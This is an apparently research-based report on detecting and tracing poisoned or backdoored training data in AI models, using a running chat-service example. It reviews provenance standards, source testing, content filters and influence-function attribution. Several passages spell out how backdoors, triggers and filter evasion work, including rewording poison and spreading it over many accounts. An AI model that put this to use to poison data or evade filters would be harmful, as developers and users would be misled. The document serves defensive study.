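The agencies say buyers should strongly consider requiring suppliers to provide a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign one for the chat-service dataset the day before anyone noticed the attack. The certificate gives the supplier a reason to investigate problems others have reported, but it doesn't require anyone to link accounts or notify buyers later.

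The document is a set of best practices and creates no legal duty. The agencies recommend the append-only database only where feasible, and they do not specify what an entry should describe. A company could therefore follow the recommendation with one entry per daily file and still have no way to look up an account.

The agencies advise against storing suspicious data. This protects future models but could hinder an investigation, because it may destroy the best clue to the rest of an attack. If a filter catches one of the attacker's coin-flip prompts, the company can search its log for similar wording only if it still has the prompt. Moving suspicious data to a separate store that no training program can read would protect the models equally well.

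### What the EU's template requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The template begins with the provider, the model and the approximate amount of each type of data, such as text or images. The provider then names the large public datasets it used and says whether it licensed private ones. For data it collected from the web, it describes its crawlers and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. The provider must also say whether it trained on data from users, including their interactions with its models, and describe the services this data came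 from. Other parts cover synthetic data and measures to respect copyright and remove illegal content.

None of this identifies individual contributions. The chat-service company would disclose that it had trained on conversations from its chat service, which it already knows. An outside researcher who found poisoned comments on a large forum could check whether a provider's list included the forum's domain. If the poison was on a small website, the domain would probably be among the 90% that the provider does not have to name, so its absence from the list would not show that the provider hadn't used it. The summary also contains no hashes, and readers cannot verify it directly.

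The lack of detail is deliberate. The law mainly aims to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and it balances this against the protection of trade secrets. A public register of individual contributions would also seriously harm users' privacy. The template is therefore weak evidence of what providers record internally, since a provider with excellent contribution records could publish the same summary as a provider with none.

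### From datasets to contributions

The table compares the standards with the kind of contribution record that an investigator needs.

| Standard | Unit | Integrity | Link to model version | Support for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS draft | Dataset, table or column | No hash or signature in the baseline fields | Through a separate model card | Identifies a dataset to drop |
| C2PA | File or collection of files | Hashes and a signature | Yes, if the model's credential lists its data | Finds models that used a file |
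| CycloneDX | Dataset or model | Optional hashes and signature | Yes, if the model card lists its datasets | Finds models that used a dataset |
| SPDX 3.0 | Dataset, file or model | Optional hashes, separate signature | Yes, through "trained on" | Finds models that used a dataset |
| SLSA | Output of a build | Signature from Level 2 | Only if the inputs include the data | Finds models if the list of inputs is complete |
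| in-toto | Files entering and leaving a step | Signature for each step | Yes, if training is one of the steps | Shows where a file entered the process |
| OpenSSF model signing | Files of one model | Signature over all hashes | Identifies the model but not its data | Separates repaired from faulty copies |
| EU template | Type of source, large datasets and web domains | None | Names the model or models covered | Confirms the use of some large sources |
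| Contribution record | One contribution, with its contributor's pseudonym | Hashes, signature and log | Yes, for each training use | Finds a user's other contributions and the affected models |

The missing contributor is the larger gap, but the link from a dataset to its models can also fail when the dataset keeps growing. Suppose the company exports its chat log every month and trains a model on each export. The attacker's first 600 conversations are in the March export, and all 1,000 are in April's. The exports have different hashes, so a search for March's hash will not find the April model, even though it also learned from those 600 conversations. The company needs either a lineage link from April's export to March's or a list of the contributions in each.

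Processing can also hide the connection. Suppose the second developer cleans the conversations, mixes them with other data and describes the result as a new dataset with the original as an ingredient. An investigator can still see that the model depends on the chat log, but not which of the 1,000 poisoned conversations remain in the new dataset.

### When a dataset description is enough

Dataset-level standards are practical because one description can cover a million conversations, and companies already have commercial reasons to write it. When IBM tested the Data & Trust Alliance's standards, the time it needed to clear a dataset for use fell by 58% for outside data and 62% for its own, according to the OASIS committee's charter. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) adds that other changes to the company's technology and processes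 contributed to the reductions. The figures measure how quickly IBM could approve data, and the test did not require anyone to find or remove a harmful contribution.

Dataset-level records are also better for privacy, because a buyer who receives only a dataset's name, licence and origin learns nothing about the people who contributed to it.

Sometimes a whole source is bad enough to discard. If the second developer trains on ten datasets of a million conversations each, it can drop the one from the chat service and retrain. This removes all 1,000 poisoned conversations, an identified fraction of 100%, without any information about the 50 accounts. It also removes 999,000 honest conversations, about a tenth of the developer's data, but the developer may prefer that loss to a long investigation. OASIS describes this kind of decision when it says that buyers could use the metadata to request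 changes to a dataset or reject it.

The chat-service company can't do the same, because the poisoned source is its entire log, so even a perfect dataset description is almost useless for targeted removal. Dropping a dataset can also fail for the buyer if another supplier's data contains copies of the same poison, which is quite likely when both suppliers crawled the same websites. Lineage fields would reveal the shared origin only if both suppliers had filled them in with enough detail.

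Companies may also mistake compliance for the ability to investigate. The chat-service company could publish OASIS metadata, sign its files with Content Credentials, list its datasets in a bill of materials and complete the EU template. It would then have good evidence of which datasets went into which model and that nobody had altered them. But if it had detached the ratings from the accounts, as Anthropic does, it might still be unable to find the other 19 conversations from the attacker's account.

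A supplier can get most of the benefits of both kinds of record by keeping the detailed ones private. In the example, the chat-service company gives the second developer an ordinary dataset description and a hash for each conversation. If the developer finds a poisoned conversation, it sends back the hash, and the company looks up the account, searches for linked accounts, and returns the hashes of the conversations to delete. The second developer learns which conversations are suspect but not who wrote them, and the company can send the same list to everyone else who bought the data.

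Such a recall works only if the supplier keeps a list of its customers and the links between contributions and accounts. The customers have to preserve the original hashes while they clean and combine the data, and record which models used each item. The standards supply formats for some of this information, but the supplier and each customer would have to write the duties into their contract.

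## Testing contributions source by source

A supplier can recall poisoned conversations only after somebody has found one. Provenance records can also help a company look for poisoned data before it releases a model, because an attacker usually controls only some of the sources. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter, developed at IBM, that relies on this. It groups data by source, trains a model with and without each group, and drops a group if the model does better without it. Baracaldo and colleagues believed it was the first poison filter to use provenance.

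### Testing with and without trusted data

The company first picks a field from the provenance record, such as the account or device, and groups the training data D by it. For each group Dᵢ it trains two models, and it drops the group if

accuracy(model trained on D without Dᵢ) > accuracy(model trained on D)

If the company has data it trusts, for instance because staff have checked it by hand, it measures both accuracies on that data. Otherwise it randomly splits each group's data between training and testing. When it tests Dᵢ, it also leaves Dᵢ out of the test data, so that an attacker's test examples can't count in favour of the attacker's training examples.

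Baracaldo and colleagues show why this matters with a small simulation. They drew 200 honest points, each with a value x and a label y of 0 or 1. The values came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10, and the probability of label 1 was 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which passes 50% at x = 0. They then added 30 poisoned points from one source, 10 at x = 10 and 20 at x = 1, all labelled 0. They trained a logistic regression on half of the points and tested it on the other half. Logistic regression is a simple model that here predicts 1 for values above some boundary.

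| Poison removed from | Learned boundary | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.84 | 82% |
| Training data only | −0.20 | 78% |
| Training and test data | −0.20 | 93% |

The model trained with the poison predicts 0 at x = 1, which matches the attacker's false labels in the test data. Removing the poison makes the boundary almost right, so the model predicts 1 there, but those predictions are scored as errors because the test labels are false. Measured accuracy falls, so the company would keep the poisoned source. The test correctly identifies the source as harmful only if the company also removes the source's test points, and it needs provenance records to identify them.

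The stated total is 240 points, but the parts add up to 230. Both comparisons also start from 82%, although the first model's accuracy should change once the poisoned test points are removed. Neither problem affects the explanation.

### Results with simulated sensors

The researchers tested the version that uses trusted data on simulated sensors, some of which sent only poisoned data. They compared it with a calibrated form of Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), an earlier method that tests data points one at a time. In one experiment, two of 12 devices supplied 200 poisoned points, which reduced accuracy by about 20%. The source test needed at least 120 trusted points to improve on no defence, and with 280 its detection was nearly perfect. RONI did poorly even with more trusted data. On images of handwritten digits, the source test helped greatly with 90 trusted images, while RONI needed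 at least 120.

The next table shows average accuracy when each device supplied 50 points. There were two classes, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Source test | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

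When few devices were compromised, the source test did worse than no defence, probably because it sometimes dropped an honest device. That removes a lot of good data when each device supplies many points. The results for heavy attacks are inconsistent. With 100 points per device, the test brought no improvement once half of the devices were compromised.

*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by largely the same team (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues), added a threshold to reduce such mistakes. The company repeatedly adds a group of trusted data to the training set and records how much accuracy changes. It then drops an untrusted source only if removing it raises accuracy by more than the average of those changes plus one standard deviation. This version still improved accuracy when 70% of the data was poisoned, whereas the method without trusted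 data stopped helping at 25%.

An attacker with several sources can also use them to protect each other from detection. In another simulation, device A supplied false labels at x = 5 and device B at x = 2.5, which moved the model's boundary to 4.54. Removing A moved the boundary back towards its correct position, but the model's predictions then conflicted with B's false labels in the test data, so accuracy fell from 89% to 78% and A passed the test. B can similarly make an honest device look harmful. The researchers propose rechecking the other sources whenever the test identifies a harmful one, which raises the number of retrainings for k sources from about k to as many as k².

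The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison*, a module in an open-source library, implements RONI and the source test with and without trusted data.

### Two hundred thousand retrainings

Testing 12 sensors one at a time takes about 12 retrainings, but the company in the chat-service example would need 200,000, one for each account. If each retraining took an hour, one machine would need almost 23 years. Rechecking could raise the number of retrainings to 40 billion.

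Even with unlimited computing power, the test would probably miss this attack. Leaving out one of the attacker's accounts removes 20 poisoned conversations and leaves 980. If 980 cause the fault just as strongly as 1,000, the models trained with and without that account misbehave equally, and all 50 accounts pass. Rechecking doesn't help, because it begins only after the test has flagged an account. Baracaldo and colleagues also suggest starting from trusted data and adding one source at a time, but 20 conversations may be too few to cause the fault on their own.

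Testing larger groups could solve both problems. Suppose the company sorts its accounts by sign-up date into 200 groups of 1,000. If the attacker opened all 50 accounts together, one of the 200 retrainings removes all the poison, along with about 4,750 honest conversations. But if the attacker spread the sign-ups evenly, no group contains more than one of the accounts and the company finds nothing. The company could group accounts by other traits, such as payment card or app version, but this works only if the attacker's accounts share one of those traits.

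Another way to save computing power is to run the test on a much smaller *proxy model*. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets. Across the datasets, the losses of models with 57 million parameters rose and fell with those of models with 760 million, although the small models took 1/175 as much computation to train. With such small models, 200,000 retrainings would take about as much computation as 1,140 full-size ones. Models with 40 million parameters were less reliable, and tracked the large ones poorly on two of the six tests.

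Training settings matter too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in step size could reverse which of two datasets looked better. After one training step of size η, the test loss changes by approximately

−η · (g_test · g_train) + (η²/2) · g_trainᵀ H g_train

where g_test and g_train are the gradients of the test and training losses and H describes how the test loss curves. With a very small η, the first term dominates, and it depends on whether the training data pushes the model in a direction that helps on the test. When Wang and colleagues used very small steps, the small models' ranking of 23 datasets correlated at more than 0.95 with that of larger, carefully tuned models.

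Both teams compared whole datasets by their average effect, which is quite different from detecting a few poisoned accounts. A small proxy model may also learn a backdoor much less reliably than a large model, as in the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues. Training the proxy in very small steps might make a backdoor even harder to detect, because the proxy learns less from each example.

For datasets with many sources, the follow-up by Baracaldo and colleagues proposes sampling. The company trains one model on 10 to 20 randomly chosen sources and another on the same sources plus the one it is testing, and repeats this several times. With 20 honest accounts and one of the attacker's, about a sixth of the conversations would be poisoned, making a general loss of quality much easier to see. For a backdoor, however, the number of poisoned examples usually matters more than their share, and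 there are still only 20. The company would also have to do this for every account. If it tested a random 1% of accounts instead, it would have about a 40% chance of including any of the attacker's 50.

Gradient-based estimates, which the next section covers, avoid retraining altogether.

### How a backdoor passes an accuracy test

The sensor experiments used poison that made the model worse in general. A backdoor, however, may have almost no effect on average accuracy, because ordinary test data rarely contains the trigger. If one test input in 10,000 contains it, a backdoor that works every time lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, which can easily be less than the random variation between training runs.

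Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained image classifiers on data poisoned with four kinds of backdoor. The classifiers labeled about 95% of ordinary images correctly, but the backdoor triggers worked 90% to 94% of the time. A company that compared average accuracy with and without the poisoned source would see little reason to drop it.

The source test can use measures other than accuracy. If users of the chat service have reported that the model describes an invented animal as real, the company can ask each retrained model about the animal and count the false answers. This makes the test useful for tracing a known fault, but before release the company usually doesn't know what to ask.

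### Filters that judge the content

A filter that examines only the content of a contribution needs no provenance, so it works on anonymous comments too. Han and colleagues' filter, SAGE, starts from a few images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. In the main tests there were 22: two clean images from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. A neural network trained on a separate image collection turns each image into a list of numbers, or features, and the filter gives each unverified image x the score

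score(x) = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ)) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ))

Here xⱼ is a verified image, gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim measures how similar two images' features are, and τ controls how much more weight the most similar images get. The filter removes images that score 0.5 or more.

Against attacks meant to make a classifier mislabel one chosen image, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in a dataset of 50,000. It removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the dataset, and about a third to half of the removed images were clean. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. On a dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. SAGE was less effective against backdoors. It cut the success rate of one from 91% to 13%, but another still worked 46% of the time.

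SAGE works only if someone has already found some of the poisoned examples and the rest resemble them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the poison more varied, though this would make it somewhat less effective. They tested SAGE only on images, so their results are little evidence of how it would perform on rated conversations.

TraceGuard, the image-and-text filter by Li and colleagues, removed 98.4% of poison and 5.4% of clean data without needing verified examples. It assumes that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples reinforce one another, which may leave a visible pattern. It takes its features from existing image and text models, so the company doesn't have to train its own model first. TraceGuard computes six measures from these features. Some test whether examples with similar images also have similar text, while others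 detect repeated phrases or test whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit the image better. TraceGuard combines the measures into five rankings, counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%, and uses the counts to decide how much to remove.

TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 attacks, although in one it also discarded 16% of the clean data. In one attack it removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate still went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of that attack, removing all the poison reduced the success rate to 1.55%. Goel and colleagues found the same problem with incomplete removal when they retrained from a partial list.

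TraceGuard missed one backdoor attack at every poisoning level Li and colleagues tested below 5% of the data. In the chat-service example, only 0.1% of the data is poisoned. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the data from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a clean mixed-source dataset. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could evade it by varying the wording. Two alternative phrasings reduced its detection rate for one backdoor to 12.67%.

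Results for text filters vary just as much. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples written to resemble ordinary training data. Most configurations caught none of them. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), by contrast, a standard quality classifier flagged all of the poison, which the researchers had not tried to disguise. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a language-model judge failed to filter out the poison in *Phantom Transfer* even when it was told exactly how the attack worked.

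### What passes a 99.9% filter

Banerjee and Aarne also estimate how much poison an attacker would need against a filter that catches 99.9% of it. They start from the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, and assume 1,150 tokens per document, or about 287,000 tokens. Only one poisoned token in a thousand passes the filter, so the attacker has to supply about 287 million. That is 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens used to train a model with 5 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The attacker would need 29 million tokens against a 99% filter.

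The estimate assumes that 250 documents would still work on a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiment. The 250 documents in that experiment also contained about 420,000 tokens, which would raise the attacker's total to 420 million. But the calculation treats the filter's misses as random, and an attacker who discovered a wording that passes could repeat it and would need far less text. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never removes clean text, though they note that real filters do. A filter that wrongly removed even 1% would discard a trillion tokens.

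In the chat-service example, a filter that caught 99.9% of the poison would leave about one of the 1,000 poisoned conversations. To get 100 past the filter, the attacker would have to submit 100,000, which takes 5,000 accounts at 20 conversations each. Buying a separate verification code and email address for each account would cost only about $730 at 2013–14 prices. But 5,000 accounts run by one person are much harder to hide than 50, if the company has kept the records that could connect them.

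## Tracing a harmful output to its training data

Suppose some of the attacker's conversations pass every filter and the company in the chat-service example releases its model. A user then reports that the model described the "wag", an invented animal, as real. The company has a prompt that reproduces the false answer, the model's weights and a log of 1,000,000 conversations. It does not yet know which conversations led to the claim, or whether anyone planted it, since models also produce false claims without an attacker.

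### Searching the text

The cheapest way to start is to search the log for words from the false answer. BM25, a standard search formula, gives a document d the score

Σ idf(t) · f(t) · (k + 1) / ( f(t) + k · (1 − b + b · |d| / avg) )

The sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t) is the number of times t occurs in the document, idf(t) is larger for rarer words, |d| / avg is the document's length relative to the average, and k and b are constants. A short conversation that repeats a rare word from the query therefore ranks near the top.

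The search doesn't need the model, but it finds every conversation that mentions wags, whether or not it affected the model. A user who gave the false claim a thumbs-down, or one who asked why dogs wag their tails, could rank as high as the attacker. The search also fails when the poison and the fault share no distinctive words, as when a model passes a preference to another model through lists of numbers.

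### The influence function

To directly measure each conversation's effect on the output, the company would have to retrain the model a million times, leaving out a different conversation each time. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a tool from statistics to estimate these effects without retraining.

Let R(w) be the average loss over all n training examples, and suppose that training has found the weights w* where R is lowest. At that point the gradient ∇R is zero. Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε. The lowest point moves to new weights w_ε, where

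∇R(w_ε) + ε · ∇L(z, w_ε) = 0

Close to w*, the gradient of R grows roughly in proportion to the distance from w*:

∇R(w_ε) ≈ H · (w_ε − w*)

H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. Substituting this into the first equation and solving for the change in the weights gives

w_ε − w* ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w*)

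Removing z from the average is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the weights move by (1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z). To find the effect on the reported output q, multiply this movement by the gradient of the loss on q:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss L(q) is low when the model is likely to give the false answer. If the result is positive, removing z would raise that loss and make the false answer less likely, so z may have contributed to it. The company can calculate this number for every conversation in the log and sort the conversations by it.

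A model with a single weight w and a loss of (w − y)²/2 on each number y shows how close the estimate comes. Training it on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 sets w to their mean, 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change w by −6/5 = −1.2. The true change is −1.5, because the mean of the other four numbers is 2.5. With a million examples, the error from removing one would be tiny, but it grows when a developer removes many influential examples together.

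Koh and Liang checked the estimate on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the classifier got wrong and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that image. They then removed each training image in turn and retrained the classifier, and the changes they measured closely matched the estimates.

The derivation assumes that training reached the lowest point of the average loss, that the loss has second derivatives, and that it is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Large language models do not meet these conditions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train neural networks until the loss stops falling, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual adjustments to H make the calculation possible but change what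 it estimates. The true effect of removing one example also varies with the randomness of retraining.

Like the source test, influence functions are weaker when many poisoned conversations plant the same claim, because removing any one of them changes almost nothing. The poisoned conversations may still rank first, since small influences can differ in size, but errors in the estimates could easily hide those differences.

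### Cheaper approximations

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang avoid computing the full matrix by approximating H⁻¹∇L(q) once for the reported output, using a technique that multiplies the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Each training example's score then requires only that example's gradient and one dot product. The company would still have to compute a gradient for each of its million conversations. Other methods simplify H further.

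*Gradient similarity*, or GradSim, leaves H out and multiplies the two gradients directly. The result shows whether a small training step on z would also make the false answer more likely. TracIn adds up such products over several checkpoints saved during training:

Σ η_t · ∇L(q, w_t) · ∇L(z, w_t)

Here w_t and η_t are the weights and step size at checkpoint t. TracIn can detect an example that influenced the model early in training, even if the finished model fits that example so well that its gradient is nearly zero. TracIn works only if the developer kept the checkpoints.

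K-FAC keeps an estimate of the curvature but treats each layer separately. It replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its exact part of the Hessian would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two matrices have 33.6 million in total. A variant called EK-FAC adds a correction.

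TrackStar compresses the gradients, then estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. It also scales the gradients to the same length so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate the ranking. Both K-FAC and TrackStar need an extra pass over the training data.

### Finding poison in image classifiers

Attackers usually plant many examples that do the same thing, so it can help to test training examples in groups. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from one misclassified input and sorts the training examples into clusters by their effect on the model's weights. It then uses a fast unlearning method to test whether removing each cluster weakens the error. It clears the clusters whose removal does not, and divides the remaining examples again until only those responsible for the error are left.

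If each round ruled out half of the remaining data, ten rounds would narrow the company's 1,000,000 conversations to about 1,000. However, if the poison is spread over two clusters and either is enough to cause the fault, unlearning one may weaken the fault only slightly. The test therefore has to measure the fault's strength, not just whether it has disappeared.

Across all the attacks they tried, Shan and colleagues found 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and over 98.4% of the examples they identified were poisoned. The method also withstood four countermeasures. These were attacks on classifiers, though, and a chat model's false claim can take many more forms than a wrong label. Other researchers have built traceback tools for encrypted data and for federated learning. A later section covers one of the federated learning papers, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to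 Federated Learning*.

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also starts from one misclassified image. The method uses EK-FAC to estimate every training image's influence on the error. It then gives the misclassified image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it, and estimates the influences again. These changes break the link between the attacker's trigger and label, so the influence of poisoned images should fall sharply, while the influence of clean images shows no clear trend. The method repeats this with several transformations and flags a training image if its influence falls sharply in nearly all of them.

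The researchers tested the method on two collections of 50,000 small images, using ResNet-18, a standard classifier. The table compares the method with flagging the images that have the highest EK-FAC scores.

| Attack | Classes | Poison found | Share of flags that were correct | Same share with EK-FAC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 10 | 100% | 13.3% | 2.9% |
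| Patch in the corner | 10 | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2.8% |
| Faint changes, with labels left correct | 10 | 19.4% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 100 | 100% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Patch in the corner | 100 | 96.9% | 37.3% | 3.2% |
| Faint changes, with labels left correct | 100 | 62.4% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

After the researchers deleted the flagged images and retrained, every attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. EK-FAC on its own achieved this in three of the six cases. However, most of the flagged images were not poisoned. In the fourth row, Delta-Influence flagged about 4,300 images, of which 125 were poisoned. Such a list could be used to delete data, but it has too many false positives to justify banning contributors.

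In the third row, the method found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images, but removing them, along with the clean images it had wrongly flagged, ended the attack. When the researchers removed the other 403 poisoned images instead, the attack still worked every time. Attribution had found the images that mattered for this fault, but to find the attacker's other 403, the developer would have needed to know where the images came from.

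More reports of the same fault make the list more accurate. On a third image collection, 49% of the flags for the patch attack were correct when the researchers used one affected test image, and 67% were correct when they used five. In one experiment, they started from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified test image. The method found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still worked after retraining. The company should therefore collect several prompts that produce the false claim and trace those, even if it already has a poisoned conversation.

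### A simple trigger and a conditional one

Tests on language models have produced conflicting results. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. The poisoned prompts began with "TY", and the models learned to change the sentiment of their replies when a prompt contained this trigger.

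Representation gradient tracing uses the model's internal features where other methods use its weights. It summarises each example with two lists of numbers from one layer: the features at the last token of the prompt, and the changes to those features that would be needed to produce the first token of the reply. It then ranks training examples by how similar their summaries are to that of the reported output.

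At least 99.7% of the 250 examples ranked highest by the researchers' method were poisoned. For six gradient-based methods, the figure was between 4% and 8%, about as good as picking at random. The researchers partly attribute this to reply length, because short replies have larger gradients and can outrank the relevant ones. When they used their own method to find harmful training examples for a model with 70 billion parameters, 98.5% of the top 100 results were correct.

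The study did not compare the method with text search. The poisoned prompts and the prompts that set off the fault all began with "TY", so a search for those letters might have worked just as well.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. In 500 poisoned examples, the question was labelled "Review Set" and contained a phrase about a "calibration protocol", and the final answer was wrong. Another 500 examples contained the same phrase, but the question was labelled "Practice Set" and the answer was right. A search for the phrase would therefore return as many harmless examples as poisoned ones.

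The researchers scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the poison comes first and about 0.1 here for a random order. When they measured influence on the loss for the whole reply, GradSim scored 0.09 and TracIn 0.48. When they measured influence on the model's raw score for the wrong answer instead, TracIn rose to 0.87. Most of each reply was a correct explanation, so averaging over all its tokens had obscured the effect of the one the attacker changed. GradSim still reached only 0.22, and two more elaborate methods, TRAK and LESS, did no better.

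To check whether the highest-ranked examples had caused the backdoor, the researchers deleted the top 500 and retrained the model. Before the deletion, the backdoor worked 80.9% of the time.

| Examples removed | Share of poison found | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Top 500 by GradSim, wrong answer | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| Top 500 by similarity of internal features | 48.7% | 56.8% |
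| Top 500 by TracIn, whole reply | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| Top 500 by TracIn, wrong answer | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

The results in the third and fourth rows varied widely between training runs. In the fifth, about 78 poisoned examples stayed in the data, too few to restore the backdoor. The researchers removed exactly as many examples as they had poisoned, a number that a company investigating a real attack would not know.

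The same approach scored 0.86 on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 but only 0.46 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Comparing internal features worked better on Llama, scoring 0.63. No version of these gradient-based methods scored above 0.31 when the researchers left out the trigger or traced the correct answer instead. A user's report is therefore much more useful if it includes the exact prompt and output.

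### Repeated claims and indirect evidence

An attacker who wants to teach the model that wags exist will probably repeat the claim in many different wordings, and repetition makes attribution harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a function that doesn't exist, and varied how many training documents expressed each fact. For a fact expressed in N documents, they counted how many of those documents ranked in the top N.

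With one relevant document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the relevant documents and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. TRAK found none when irrelevant documents copied the format of the test question. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the relevant documents.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then

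∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇( −log( p / (1 − p) ) )

The left side is the gradient of the usual training loss, and the right side contains the gradient of an alternative loss, the negative log-odds. When the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the alternative. The tokens that state the fact then contribute very little to the document's gradient, and most of it comes from the other tokens.

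The researchers therefore switched to the log-odds gradient and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by a form of gradient similarity from 1% to 100%. Switching the gradient alone raised it to 35%. On a separate benchmark of real facts, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained. Accuracy on those facts fell by 30% when they ranked documents with EK-FAC's usual scores, and by 46% when they made both changes. Both changes are easy to make, so some of the poor results for gradient-based methods may come from how researchers applied the methods.

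These experiments fine-tuned an existing model. Sindlinger and colleagues tested pretraining, using GPT-2-type models with at most a few hundred million parameters, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without any of the sentences they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

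On average they did, but the results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best influence method reached only 30%, while BM25 reached 100%. For facts, the best influence method reached 35% in one training corpus and 26% in another. K-FAC was the most consistent method and GradSim the weakest. BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the four grammatical patterns.

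Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the output. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. These sentences may have helped the model learn the fact. An investigator who treated them as poison would blame contributors who had only mentioned Paris. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in attribution could lead to unwarranted blame.

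### When deleting influential examples changes little

If an example strongly influences a behaviour, deleting it should weaken that behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using the behaviour of declining to answer questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of the fine-tuning data predicted to strengthen this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their replies, and retrained from the same starting point each time.

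Deleting or doubling the examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and was no more reliable than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the replies worked much better. Replacing them with refusals made the models decline more often, and replacing them with attempts to answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than with random examples.

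The researchers found much the same when they tested whether the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. Its score on one benchmark fell only from 0.84 to 0.83 when they deleted the examples that supposedly supported refusal. It fell to 0.42 when they rewrote those examples to comply, and to 0.63 when they rewrote random examples instead.

This seems to contradict the conditional backdoor experiment, in which deletion almost eliminated the fault. The likely explanation is that the backdoor existed only because of the 500 poisoned examples, while a model can learn to decline questions from its pretraining and from thousands of other examples. Removing 2.5% of the fine-tuning data leaves most of that training data in place. The wag is more like the backdoor, since few honest users would have mentioned such an animal. If the attacker had instead made the model slightly more flattering,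 deleting the most influential conversations might have achieved little even if the ranking were correct.

### From flagged conversations to accounts

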